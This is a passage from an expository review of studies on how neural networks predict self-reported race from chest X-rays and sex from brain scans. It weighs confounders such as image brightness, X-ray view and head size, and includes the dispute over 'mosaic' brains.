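| Random noise added | no | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | no | 0.64–0.72 |
| Region highlighted by a saliency map covered | no | 0.67 or more |
| Lungs removed | no | 0.85–0.87 |
| Only the lungs kept | no | 0.68–0.74 |

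A 4 × 4 image is just 16 grey squares. Its AUC is about the same as the 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body build, so a rough impression of the patient's build might be enough to produce it. Most of the signal depends on finer detail. Measured by squared effect size, 32 × 32 images preserve about 15% of the separation found at 512 × 512, and 80 × 80 images preserve just under half.

The team capped the bright pixels because Black adults have denser bones than White adults on average, and dense bone looks whiter on an X-ray. Capping makes all bone above a certain density look the same. The AUC hardly changed, so the networks did not need bone brightness. The outlines of the bones were still in the images, however, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

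The average brightness of different tissues also did not predict race (AUC 0.50), but averaging discards a lot of information. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) predicted race from the number of pixels at each grey level, ignoring their positions, with an AUC of 0.77.

For the cropping tests, the team divided each X-ray into nine equal squares, partly to check whether the networks were using the markers that radiographers place near the edge of the picture. The networks do not need these markers, since the central square alone gave an AUC of 0.82. The squares in the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, those in the middle row 0.81 or 0.82, and those in the bottom row 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75.

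The paper concludes that one ninth of an image is usually almost as good as the whole. This overstates the result, since the AUC was about 0.91 with eight of the nine squares, and the central square alone provides less than half of that separation. No single square is essential, but the upper part of the image contains more information about race than the lower part.

The figures for noise and blur are uncertain. The 2021 version's supplement gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur, but the 2022 paper gives 0.64 to 0.72 for blur. One version may have the wrong labels. The supplement also gives 0.79 to 0.88 after covering the highlighted regions, a smaller loss than the 2022 paper's minimum of 0.67 suggests.

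### What a retrained network can prove

If a new network trained on altered images achieves a high AUC, those images still contain information about race, but the original network may not have used that information. For example, the original network might have relied entirely on the shape of the chest. High-pass filtering obscures broad shapes, so a new network trained on the filtered images would have to use something else, perhaps the texture of the lungs.

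A low AUC after retraining is more informative, as in the retinal studies of sex and anaemia, because it suggests that the change to the image removed something important. In Gichoya and colleagues' study, the AUC fell far only when the changes removed nearly everything from the image.

If the original network still performs well on altered images, it does not depend on what was removed. It had an AUC of at least 0.85 without the lungs, so it clearly used information from elsewhere. But a poor result is ambiguous, as it was when Wang and colleagues covered the retinal vessels. Performance dropped when only the lungs were visible, which might be because the lungs contain less information about race, or because the network was unaccustomed to images of lungs on a black background.

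Cutting a region out of an X-ray leaves its outline behind. After the lungs are removed, a network could still measure their size and shape from the hole, so this test cannot show that the lungs contribute nothing to the race signal.

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect disease from MIMIC-CXR images that showed only the lungs and a margin around them. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal values. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.64 for networks trained on whole X-rays. On CheXpert images, which come from another hospital, the AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.62. The lungs and their surroundings therefore contain some information about race, but less of it carried over to the other hospital. These AUCs are low because the networks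 had learned to detect disease. Sutariya and Petersen stress that a network that can learn race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis.

### Why removing one part at a time fails

Removing one part of an image works as a test only if the information is nowhere else. Suppose two regions each separate Black from White patients with an effect size of 1.6, and their readings have a correlation of 0.9 within each group. By the formula used earlier for the retinal features, their combined effect size is

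1.6 × √(2/(1 + 0.9)) = 1.64.

The AUC is 0.88 with both regions and 0.87 with either one alone. Removing one region at a time would make each look irrelevant, even though together they contain the whole signal.

The frequency bands probably contain much of the same information. If the six bands in the earlier table contained independent information, a network trained on all of them should have had an AUC of about 0.99, but the network trained on everything between diameters 10 and 150 reached 0.91. Part of the gap may be a limit of the network, which reached only 0.94 on unfiltered X-rays.

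Researchers could test this by comparing the mistakes of networks trained on different bands or squares. If a network trained only on the top left of the X-ray misclassifies the same patients as one trained only on the centre, both are probably using the same property. Unrelated mistakes would probably mean there are several separate signals. The study reports how accurate each network was, but not whether the networks agreed about individual patients.

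Whether anyone could remove the race signal depends partly on whether it comes from many features of an X-ray or just one. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can make a network "colorblind" by stripping race from its images, because no filter, mask or reduction in resolution removed the signal without ruining the picture. They would be right if X-rays contain dozens of unrelated signs of race. But a single property of the whole image, such as the way a machine adjusts contrast, could also produce the same results, and researchers who identified it might be able to correct for it.

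## Where the race signal in X-rays may come from

Since 2022, researchers have suggested that the race signal comes from the image's brightness, the way radiographers take it, the patient's anatomy and build, or a mixture of these. There is evidence for each, but it is less clear how much of the networks' accuracy any of them can explain.

### Brightness without anatomy

Burns and colleagues predicted race in a set of 298,827 chest X-rays using only the percentage of an image's pixels at each of 255 grey levels. Their best AUC was 0.77, for distinguishing Black patients from all others.

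That figure probably overstates what brightness reveals about race, because it comes from a dataset that pooled X-rays from three American health systems with MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. About 40% of the health systems' images were of Black patients, compared with 18% in MIMIC-CXR. A model that only recognised which images came from Boston, perhaps from the way that hospital processes them, would predict race with an AUC of about 0.63. The AUC for brightness was 0.60 within MIMIC-CXR and ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 within the three health systems.

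Black patients' images had more dark grey pixels, which often show background, skin, muscle or lung, and fewer of the light grey pixels typical of bone. But an X-ray overlays everything the rays pass through, so a grey level does not identify a tissue. The pixel counts also depend on body build, since a broad patient fills more of the frame.

Exposure settings might explain the difference in brightness. Radiographers choose the tube voltage, which affects how easily the rays pass through the body, and the exposure, which is the quantity of rays. Burns and colleagues tested both settings on images from one model of mobile bedside machine at Emory. Fixing the voltage raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.75. Restricting the exposure as well lowered it to 0.40, worse than guessing, which suggests that the training was unstable. When the team also limited the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, the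 AUC returned to 0.67.

Networks given the whole image predicted race with an AUC of 0.99, with or without these restrictions. The machine's voltage and exposure settings therefore explain little of the race signal, and overall brightness does not explain much more. At Emory, brightness counts predicted race with an AUC of 0.69. Measured by squared effect size, this is about 4% of the separation that the whole-image networks achieved.

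### The position of the patient

In a standard chest X-ray, called a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the rays enter through the back. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have an anteroposterior (AP) view, in which the rays enter from the front, often from a portable machine at the bedside. An AP view makes the heart look larger and the collarbones appear higher. Yayan (2026) points out in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* that the choice of view is closely associated with the patient's condition. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, a network can use the view as a clue to race.

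William Lotter argued in a 2024 study, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, that technical factors such as the view affect race prediction. Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as evidence that these factors contribute heavily. Bachina, Garin and colleagues also argue, in *Not So Black and White* (2023), that confounders are responsible for the race signal.

The view alone can't explain an AUC of 0.97, however. Suppose the share of AP views is p₁ in one group and p₀ in the other. A network that recognised the view perfectly and used nothing else would have

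AUC = (1 + p₁ − p₀)/2.

With shares of 70% and 50%, the AUC is 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points. How staff position the patient's arms, how closely they crop the image and which software processes it could also add to the signal. Almost all the images from the mobile machines at Emory were probably AP views, yet networks predicted race from them with an AUC of 0.99.

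### Correcting for the view in diagnosis

The X-ray view may matter more for diagnosis than for explaining the race signal. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied underdiagnosis, or wrongly calling a sick patient healthy. Their models made this error more often with patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes.

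Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* that Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. To see how this could work, suppose a model has learned that bedside X-rays (AP views) usually show illness. It might give sick patients an average score of 0.7 on AP views and 0.5 on PA views. A single threshold of 0.6 would then miss a larger share of sick patients with PA views, and so a larger share of sick patients in any racial group that has more PA views. Lowering the threshold for PA views would catch more of these patients without retraining the model.

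Lotfinia and colleagues found that the view accounts for only part of the racial differences in models' errors. They tested 117 chest X-ray models for differences between racial groups in false positives, where a model flags a finding that is not there. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 per 100 X-rays in Boston and 6 per 100 at Stanford. When they compared only patients with the same hospital, view and age band, the difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

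The groups' AUCs did not differ significantly within either hospital. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the models raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. They also detected fewer of the findings in the Hispanic patients, 50% compared with 70% in the White patients. A model would produce this pattern if it ranked patients about equally well in both groups but gave one group lower scores overall. Separate thresholds for each group could correct that, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test them.

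### Generated X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used counterfactual images to look for the features that affected a race classifier's score. They trained a generator to redraw each X-ray so that it still looked like the original and received a similar score from the classifier. They then changed the generator's internal settings one at a time, kept those that shifted the score most, and asked a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists to describe how the images changed.

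Three changes raised the score for "Black": bones that stood out more, less volume at the top of the lungs, and collarbones that sat lower relative to the lungs. The last two involve the upper chest, where Gichoya and colleagues found the most information about race in their cropping tests.

The panel suspected that the height of the collarbones reflected the X-ray view. Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often, so the panel expected them to have more bedside (AP) X-rays and therefore higher collarbones. The classifier instead associated higher collarbones with White patients, who made up a larger share of the AP views than of the PA views in its training data. If this explains the association, collarbone height would mislead the classifier at a hospital with the opposite pattern.

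Bones that stand out in an X-ray may be denser, but Lang and colleagues caution that differences in bone density may come from people's environments and not from inherited biology. Capping the brightest pixels barely affected Gichoya and colleagues' results, so networks do not need bright bone to predict race. Lang and colleagues' generated images give researchers specific features to measure, but their study did not test how much of the classifier's accuracy those features explain.

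### Describing the differences in words

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, developed a system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. One model writes a short report on each image in a small sample, and a language model uses the reports and images to propose differences. Another model then scores each proposal c on the full sets A and B:

s = (average match between c and the images in A) − (average match between c and the images in B).

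To study race, the team trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with equal numbers from Asian, Black and White patients. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then gave RadDiff only the images that the classifier had labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence.

The descriptions of the White group mentioned drug ports ending at a particular point near the heart, breathing tubes at a particular height, and large hiatal hernias, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian group emphasised normal findings, compared with none for the White group. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction is driven largely by non-biological confounders.

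The results do not support so strong a conclusion, because they show only that the two sets of images differ, not that the classifier used those differences. The team could have tested this by erasing the tubes and ports to see whether the predictions changed. They also did not balance the race sample by age and sex, although they had done so in a separate analysis of pneumonia deaths, so the White patients may simply have been older or sicker. Gichoya and colleagues' networks could still predict race from X-rays with no recorded abnormality.

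RadDiff also describes differences using the vocabulary of radiology reports, which may have no words for a hidden signal. Even for differences that radiologists can describe, RadDiff's top answer was correct only 47% of the time on the team's benchmark and 23% of the time on the hardest cases.

### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that most of the signal comes from physical differences between patients, and some comes from how the images are taken. The evidence for this comes mainly from ruling out other explanations. The signal remains when researchers hold the machine model, voltage and exposure constant, and it carries over to other hospitals. It also appears in CT scans, which have no AP or PA view and measure brightness on a calibrated scale. This explanation does not require race to be a biological category, because diet, work, illness and access to care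 can make bodies differ between social groups.

Body mass index is unlikely to be the physical difference behind the race signal, since the Emory networks that predicted race with an AUC of 0.99 put patients in the right body-mass category only about half the time.

Most of the signal is still unexplained. At Emory, brightness counts explain about 4% of the networks' separation, and age, sex, disease and body build, combined as described earlier, explain about 3%. Even if these did not overlap, more than 90% would remain. None of these studies built a simple model from measured bone density, lung shape, collarbone position, tissue distribution and acquisition settings. The AUC of such a model would show how much of the signal those features explain.

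### Whether disease models encode race

A disease model may not retain the information about race that an image can contain. To check whether it does, researchers freeze the trained network and train a new final layer to predict race, as Sutariya and Petersen did. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used this method on models of chest, eye and skin disease and found that the models retained significant information about patients' age, sex and race.

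*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray foundation model encoded more demographic information than three experienced radiologists could detect in a comparison on 480 images.

Sutariya and Petersen's AUC of 0.64 is far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues' network reached for Black patients from the same hospital, mainly because only Gichoya and colleagues trained their whole network to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen trained theirs on disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race. Training on disease did not directly favor preserving details that were useless for diagnosis, and the new layer could use only the details that remained.

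Sutariya and Petersen's test was also harder in other ways. It included Hispanic patients, whom Gichoya and colleagues left out. They also sampled the test images so that each disease was about equally common in every racial group, which made disease a poor clue to race. Measured by squared effect size, the separation between groups at an AUC of 0.64 is about 3% of the separation at 0.98.

Foundation models retain more information about race because their training is less specific. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six networks, four of them trained on everyday pictures. Simple classifiers could distinguish Black from White patients using the networks' internal values, with an average AUC of 0.83. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, from Glocker's group at Imperial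 College London, found larger differences between racial groups inside a foundation model than inside one trained only on Stanford's X-rays.

### Whether the diagnosis uses race

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models trained on the Boston and Stanford datasets use the information about race they encode. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, the disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Learning to diagnose disease had therefore added little or no information about race, which suggests that the models were not using it much as a shortcut.

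Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use race to classify disease. They fitted a linear regression that predicted a network's internal values from the patient's race, subtracted those predictions, and retrained the disease classifier on what remained. Its AUC fell by only 0.0015 on average. Removing heart failure in the same way lowered the AUC by 0.018, even though the networks encoded heart failure less strongly than race.

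The subtraction removed only the linear part of the signal. A more flexible network could still predict race from the remaining values with an AUC of 0.91, so a flexible disease model might use race in ways this test would miss. When the team used a non-linear method to erase five characteristics, race and sex still mattered least, about a fifth as much as heart failure.

Differences in performance between racial groups are weak evidence that a model uses race. Yang and colleagues argue that encoding race leads to such gaps, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether models that encode a trait more strongly are also less fair. But Kim and colleagues did not find larger AUC gaps in networks that depended more on race. The gaps averaged 0.069, and many may have been noise, since Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would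 produce a gap of about 0.046 in the same Boston data.

The gaps in false-positive rates occur even when the network has not learned about race. Lotfinia and colleagues trained disease classifiers on the output of a network with random weights and found a median gap of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for the public networks.

Reducing how strongly a model encodes race does not reliably close the gaps in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs, which lowered the AUC for race on Stanford's images from 0.62 to 0.59 and left diagnosis almost as accurate. The average gap in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but rose slightly in Boston, from 0.033 to 0.035.

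## Sex from brain scans and the dispute over male and female brains

Researchers mostly agree that a classifier can tell men from women using brain scans, but they disagree about what that means. In 2015, Joel, Berman and colleagues argued in *Sex beyond the genitalia* that human brains do not come in a male and a female kind. A few months later, Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016) replied in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females* with a classifier that identified sex correctly 93% of the time.

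### The mosaic argument

Joel and colleagues set two conditions for dividing brains into male and female. Men and women would have to overlap very little on individual features, and the features within each brain would have to be consistently typical of one sex. In MRI scans of more than 1,400 people, they found extensive overlap in every feature. They then tested the second condition, which they called internal consistency.

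1. Measure many brain regions and keep those with the largest sex differences. In the first group, of 281 people, the team kept 10 of 116 regions, with effect sizes of 0.70 to 0.84.
2. For each region, define a "male-end" zone that contains the most extreme 33% of men and a "female-end" zone that contains the most extreme 33% of women. Everything between them is intermediate.
3. Count a brain as internally consistent if all its regions fall in the same zone. Count it as substantially variable, or a mosaic, if it has at least one male-end region and at least one female-end region.

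In the first group, 35% of brains were mosaics and 6% were internally consistent. Across all the brain analyses, 23% to 53% were mosaics and about 1% to 10% were internally consistent. The remaining brains mixed intermediate regions with regions from one end. By this definition, mosaics were a majority in only one of the seven analyses, although the paper's summary describes most brains as mosaics.

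The regions were somewhat correlated. If the ten regions in the first group had been unrelated within each sex, about 68% of brains would have been mosaics, roughly twice the actual share.

### How overlapping features can separate two groups

Chekroud and colleagues used brain scans of 1,566 people aged 19 to 35. They trained a simple statistical model on the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the volumes of deeper structures, then tested it on 400 people whose data they had held back. They accepted that no single feature separates the sexes, but pointed out that no single feature separates cats from dogs either.

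A small example shows how both teams can be right. Suppose men and women differ by d = 0.7 on each of several brain features, and the features are unrelated within each sex. One feature alone identifies a person's sex correctly Φ(0.7/2) = 64% of the time. Since the squares of independent effect sizes add up, n features have a combined effect size of

D = 0.7 × √n.

*Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) describes this kind of combined distance, known as Mahalanobis' D. With ten features, D is 2.21 and the accuracy rises to Φ(2.21/2) = 87%.

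The mosaic test counts the same people as mosaics if they have at least one male-end feature and at least one female-end feature among the ten. The male end of a feature covers the most extreme 33% of men, and it starts 0.44 standard deviations above the male average, or 1.14 above the female average. About 12.7% of women are also in that range. The chance that a woman has no male-end features is therefore 0.873¹⁰, or 26%. The chance that she has no female-end features is 0.67¹⁰, or 2%, and the chance that she has neither kind is 0.2%. The share of women who are mosaics is 1 − 0.26 − 0.02 + 0.002, or about 73%, and it is the same for men.

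| Number of features | Sex classified correctly | Mosaic brains | Internally consistent brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 97% | 98% | almost none |

As the number of features grows, classification improves and nearly everyone becomes a mosaic. If the features were instead perfectly correlated, every brain would be internally consistent, but accuracy would stay at 64% because the extra features would add no information. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate even when nearly every brain is a mosaic.

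Measurements of real brain regions are correlated, so each adds less information than in this example. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, ten measurements would give an accuracy of about 72%. Classifiers compensate by using many more.

### What the mosaic test can detect

Del Giudice and colleagues criticised the test itself in 2015. In their simulations, mosaics outnumbered consistent profiles until the correlations between features exceeded about 0.40 to 0.70, as Del Giudice (2021) recounts in *Binary thinking about the sex binary*. They also applied the test to the faces of different primate species, which are plainly distinct, and found that only 1.1% to 5.1% of the faces were internally consistent.

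Joel (2015), in *Response to "Mosaic Brains?"*, argued that the primate result supports her method. None of the primate faces were mosaics, so consistent faces outnumbered mosaic ones, and by her criterion the test correctly distinguished separate species. In humans, mosaic brains outnumber consistent ones.

That is a fair reply, but the species overlapped by less than 10% on individual facial features. The primate comparison shows that the test can detect groups that differ greatly on each feature, but not that it can detect groups that differ mainly in how their features combine.

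A high share of mosaics does not rule out two distinguishable groups, as one of Joel and colleagues' own comparisons shows. They analysed ten strongly gender-stereotyped activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows, in 263 American students. They reported that the students could be meaningfully grouped into two categories by sex, even though 55% were mosaics and only 1.2% were internally consistent.

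Del Giudice's best argument is an analogy with faces. People can tell men's faces from women's with high accuracy and rank faces from more male to more female, even though individual faces combine male-typical and female-typical features. Faces also vary enough within each sex for people to identify individuals. A male-female scale can therefore be meaningful without describing everything about a face, and the same could be true of a brain.

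Joel's best argument is that predicting people's sex from their brains is a different problem from predicting their brains from their sex. She accepts that a classifier can do the first. But when the groups are of equal size, sex accounts for only d²/(d² + 4) of the variation in the size of a region with an effect size of d. This is 11% for d = 0.7 and 2% for d = 0.3, so from knowing that someone is a woman, we can predict little about the size of any one region in her brain.

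In a later paper, *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, Joel's group predicted sex with about 80% accuracy but found that the brain types common in women were also common in men. Del Giudice replies that when software groups photographs of faces without data on sex, the groups also tend to mix men and women. Such software groups people by the largest patterns of variation, which may not be the ones that distinguish the sexes.

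The evidence supports Joel's claim, which Chekroud and colleagues also accept, that brains do not fall into two types, each internally uniform, but not the stronger view that a male-female scale is meaningless.

### The head-size problem

A classifier may identify sex accurately simply because men have bigger heads on average. *Both brain size and biological sex contribute to variation in white matter* reports that the volume inside the skull in healthy middle-aged adults averaged 1,668 millilitres in men and 1,456 in women. The effect size is about 1.8, far larger than for any single region in the first mosaic sample. Most regions are larger in larger brains, so a network can estimate head size from almost any part of a scan.

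Ebel, Domin and colleagues (2023) report in *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* that Sanchis-Segura and colleagues predicted sex with 84% accuracy from head size alone. Accuracy from regional volumes was over 80%, but it fell to about 60% after each volume was divided by head size raised to a power specific to that region. Chekroud and colleagues' accuracy fell similarly, from 93% to 70%, when they regressed out head size. It stayed at 92% when they only left out the measurements of head size, probably because the remaining volumes still reflected head size.

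Eliot and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in 2021 and found few differences between men's and women's brains beyond size, and those were small. Ebel and colleagues report that 8 of the 12 sex-prediction studies in that review had not corrected for brain size. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* reports that Williams and colleagues disputed the review, arguing that many of its studies were small and had adjusted poorly for size. Williams and colleagues found several structural sex differences in 40,028 people, even after correcting for brain and body size.

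Matching men and women on head size gives a very different result from regressing head size out. Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues compared the two methods in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias* (2023), using detailed maps of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. They tested each classifier on an ordinary group, in which men had larger heads, and on a group matched for head size.

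| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary group | Accuracy, size-matched group |
|---|---|---|
| No control for head size | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Head size regressed out | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Men and women matched on head size | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Matched, then regressed out | 85.7% | 92.6% |

The classifier with no control for head size clearly relied on it, since its accuracy dropped by almost 18 points when head size was no longer informative. But a classifier trained on people matched for head size was right 92.6% of the time in the matched group, so it must have used something else.

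Ebel and colleagues independently identified sex from brain scans with over 92% accuracy in 1,166 size-matched people from north-eastern Germany. Without retraining, the same model was 85% accurate on younger adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study. No single brain region was essential, and accuracy rose with the number of people in the training set.

### Why regression removes too much

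The low accuracy after regression is partly a result of the method. Suppose the volume x of a region depends on head size T and also differs between the sexes for some other reason:

x = aT + bs + noise,

where s is 1 for men and 0 for women. Researchers usually fit one line relating x to T across everyone and subtract it. Because men have larger heads, the line wrongly attributes part of the difference b to head size. The sex difference that remains is

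b(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between sex and head size. With an effect size of 1.8 for head size and equal numbers of men and women, r² is about 0.45. The correction therefore removes nearly half of a sex difference that has nothing to do with head size.

Wiersch and colleagues' results show signs of this overcorrection. They report no size bias after regression, because larger-brained people were no longer more likely to be classified as male. But their table shows a significant bias in the opposite direction in the ordinary group. Women classified as female had larger heads than those classified as male, and men classified as male had smaller heads than those classified as female. A regression line that is too steep for male-typical features would produce this pattern.

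Matching avoids the problem but creates unusual groups. When the white-matter study matched people for skull volume, both sexes averaged about 1,560 millilitres, which is large for a woman and small for a man. Some of the remaining differences could come from comparing large-headed women with small-headed men. Still, the matched results are good evidence that structural scans contain information about sex beyond head size, and they suggest that the 60% to 70% figures from regression are too low.

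Head size may also explain why some classifiers identify birth-assigned sex less accurately in transgender people. Wiersch and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier was right for 93% to 95% of cisgender people but only 61.5% of transgender people. Some researchers took such results as evidence that transgender people's brains partly match their gender identity, but a classifier that relies on head size would also make more mistakes if transgender people's heads were intermediate in size, as some studies have found. The size-matched classifier was right 91% and 94% of the time in two groups that included both cisgender and transgender people.

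### Diffusion scans

Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water in the brain. Water moves more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, and fractional anisotropy measures how strongly this movement is concentrated in one direction. In *Brain Differences Between Men and Women*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a three-dimensional network on fractional anisotropy maps from 1,065 healthy young adults. The network classified sex with about 93% accuracy.

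The white-matter study found that both brain size and sex contribute to variation in diffusion measurements, so the accuracy alone does not show that men's and women's fibres are organised differently. Training a network on size-matched people would show how much of the accuracy depends on size, as it did for structural scans.

### A network for brain activity

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers often scan people at rest and calculate functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together. In *Sex Classification by Resting State Brain Connectivity* (2019), Weis, Patil and colleagues trained a classifier on one group and tested it on two others. *Deep learning inductive biases for fMRI time series classification* (2025) reports AUCs of around 0.90 for simple classifiers on Human Connectome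 Project data, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% by the formulas used earlier.

*Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences* (Ryali, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known network, built by a Stanford team. Most earlier classifiers used one average connection strength for each pair of brain regions. This network received the changing signals, and its filters moved along them in time to find recurring patterns. The team used about 1,500 scans from the Human Connectome Project and other sites in the United States and Europe. Stanford Medicine (2024) reports that the network identified sex with more than 90% accuracy.

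The team then used explanation software to estimate how much each region contributed to the predictions. The largest contributions came from the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves, and from the striatum and limbic network, which are involved in learning and reward. The newsletter Beautiful Minds lists the posterior cingulate cortex, the precuneus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as the most consistent parts of the default mode network. It also reports effect sizes above 1.5 in the striatum and limbic network.

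In *Not so binary or generalizable*, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) objected that the network misclassified 18% of people in outside data, which they say is no better than the average for earlier studies. They also objected to a plot in which men and women formed two completely separate clusters. The plot used only measures derived from the network, chosen because they differed most between the sexes in the same people it showed. They argue that such a separation is trivial with millions of parameters and 1,500 observations.

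Their criticism of the plot is convincing. If each group's scores follow a normal curve of the same width, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to an effect size of about 1.83, which is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations. The combined scores of two equal groups have two peaks only if this gap is more than two standard deviations, so here they would have a single peak. Even at 90% accuracy, scores in the middle would be only about 15% less common than scores at the peaks. *Deep learning models reveal sex differences in human functional brain organization*, a blog post by Bownds (2024), presents the study as strong evidence against a continuum, but these accuracies are compatible with one.

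The accuracy at other sites was 82%, which is well above chance, and the drop is similar to the one for predicting sex from retinal photographs. Lockhart and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the accuracy fails to generalise. Brain scans do contain a signal of sex, but it does not divide brains into two distinct categories.

Lockhart and colleagues' objection about brain size is harder to answer. Ryali and colleagues did not analyse total brain volume, and Lockhart and colleagues cite earlier work on data from the same project in which brain size contributed to sex classification even from functional scans. In *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, Leming and Suckling (2021) developed an algorithm to balance several confounding factors between men and women in UK Biobank scans. Retraining the Stanford network on men and women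 matched for brain size would test the objection directly.

Lockhart and colleagues argue that nobody can explain such a network without misrepresenting it, because a network that a simple account could explain would not need millions of parameters. This claim is too strong, because a network can help researchers find a feature that they then measure more simply, as the ECG studies of weak heart pumping suggest. But the highlighted regions are only locations, and they are involved in many kinds of thought and emotion. The effect sizes above 1.5 may also describe quantities calculated by a network trained to separate the sexes, rather than ordinary brain activity.

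Other studies have found more specific differences in connectivity. Luo, Hettwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy*, analysed scans of 3,355 people aged 5 to 23 from four datasets. Connections between brain networks were stronger in males, while connections within networks, especially the default mode network, were stronger in females. Other laboratories can calculate and compare these differences. The difference in the default mode network also fits the Stanford result, though the abstract gives no figure for how accurately these differences alone would classify sex.

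### Links with behaviour

Ryali and colleagues also trained models to predict performance on cognitive tests from brain activity. One model worked only in men, and another only in women. The team concluded that the sex differences in brain activity matter for behaviour.

Models linking brain activity to behaviour are often fragile, and one trained on any particular group may do worse on another. If a model trained on one sex fails in the other, the cause could be this fragility or a difference in how men and women use their brains for the same task. Comparing its performance with that of models trained on random mixed-sex groups would show how much of the failure is due to sex.

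In *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026) studied 978 young adults from the Human Connectome Project who had each done seven tasks in the scanner, including gambling, language and memory tasks. For each task, they mapped how activity across the cortex related to 57 measures of behaviour, separately in men and women. They then checked whether the men's and women's maps differed more than maps from randomly mixed groups did.

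None of the 399 combinations of task and behaviour differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The largest discrepancy was for vocabulary and activity during the language task, where the men's and women's maps had a correlation of 0.74, compared with an average of 0.87 for mixed groups. Liu and colleagues studied activity during tasks and Ryali and colleagues mainly used connectivity at rest, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, the newer study gives little reason to expect large sex differences in how brain activity relates to behaviour.

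Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on different kinds of data from the same people.

| Data | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | 91% |
| Behaviour without grip strength | 76% |
| Brain activity during the seven tasks | 88% |
| Regional brain volumes | 86% |
| Regional brain volumes, total grey matter regressed out | 65% |

The figure for brain activity may be somewhat too high, because the team chose the regions using the same people they later tested. The 65% figure is probably too low, because regression can remove real sex differences.

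For each person, the team calculated how confidently each classifier identified their sex. These scores were almost unrelated across brain activity, relative brain volume and behaviour, with correlations below 0.07. A woman with very female-typical brain activity was therefore hardly more likely than other women to have female-typical brain volumes or behaviour. Noise in the scores would weaken the correlations, but the result suggests that a classifier's confidence in identifying someone's sex from their brain is a poor guide to their behaviour.

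The paper also reports that fewer than 7% of women and 2% of men were classified correctly by all 16 of its models. Ordinary errors could produce percentages this low, so they aren't strong support for the mosaic view. If 16 models were each right 78% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, all of them would be right for only 2% of people.

### Innate causes and experience

Accurate classification does not show that a difference is innate. By adulthood, men and women have had different hormones, upbringings, jobs and illnesses, any of which might affect the brain. Stanford Medicine notes that the Ryali study does not address whether the differences arise early in life or result from hormones or social circumstances.

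Studies of children rule out some explanations based on adult life. *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* (2025) mapped the position and shape of each person's brain networks, and its classifiers predicted sex with high accuracy. The differences appeared in more than one large group of young people. However, children have already been treated as boys or girls for years, and many in these age groups have started puberty.

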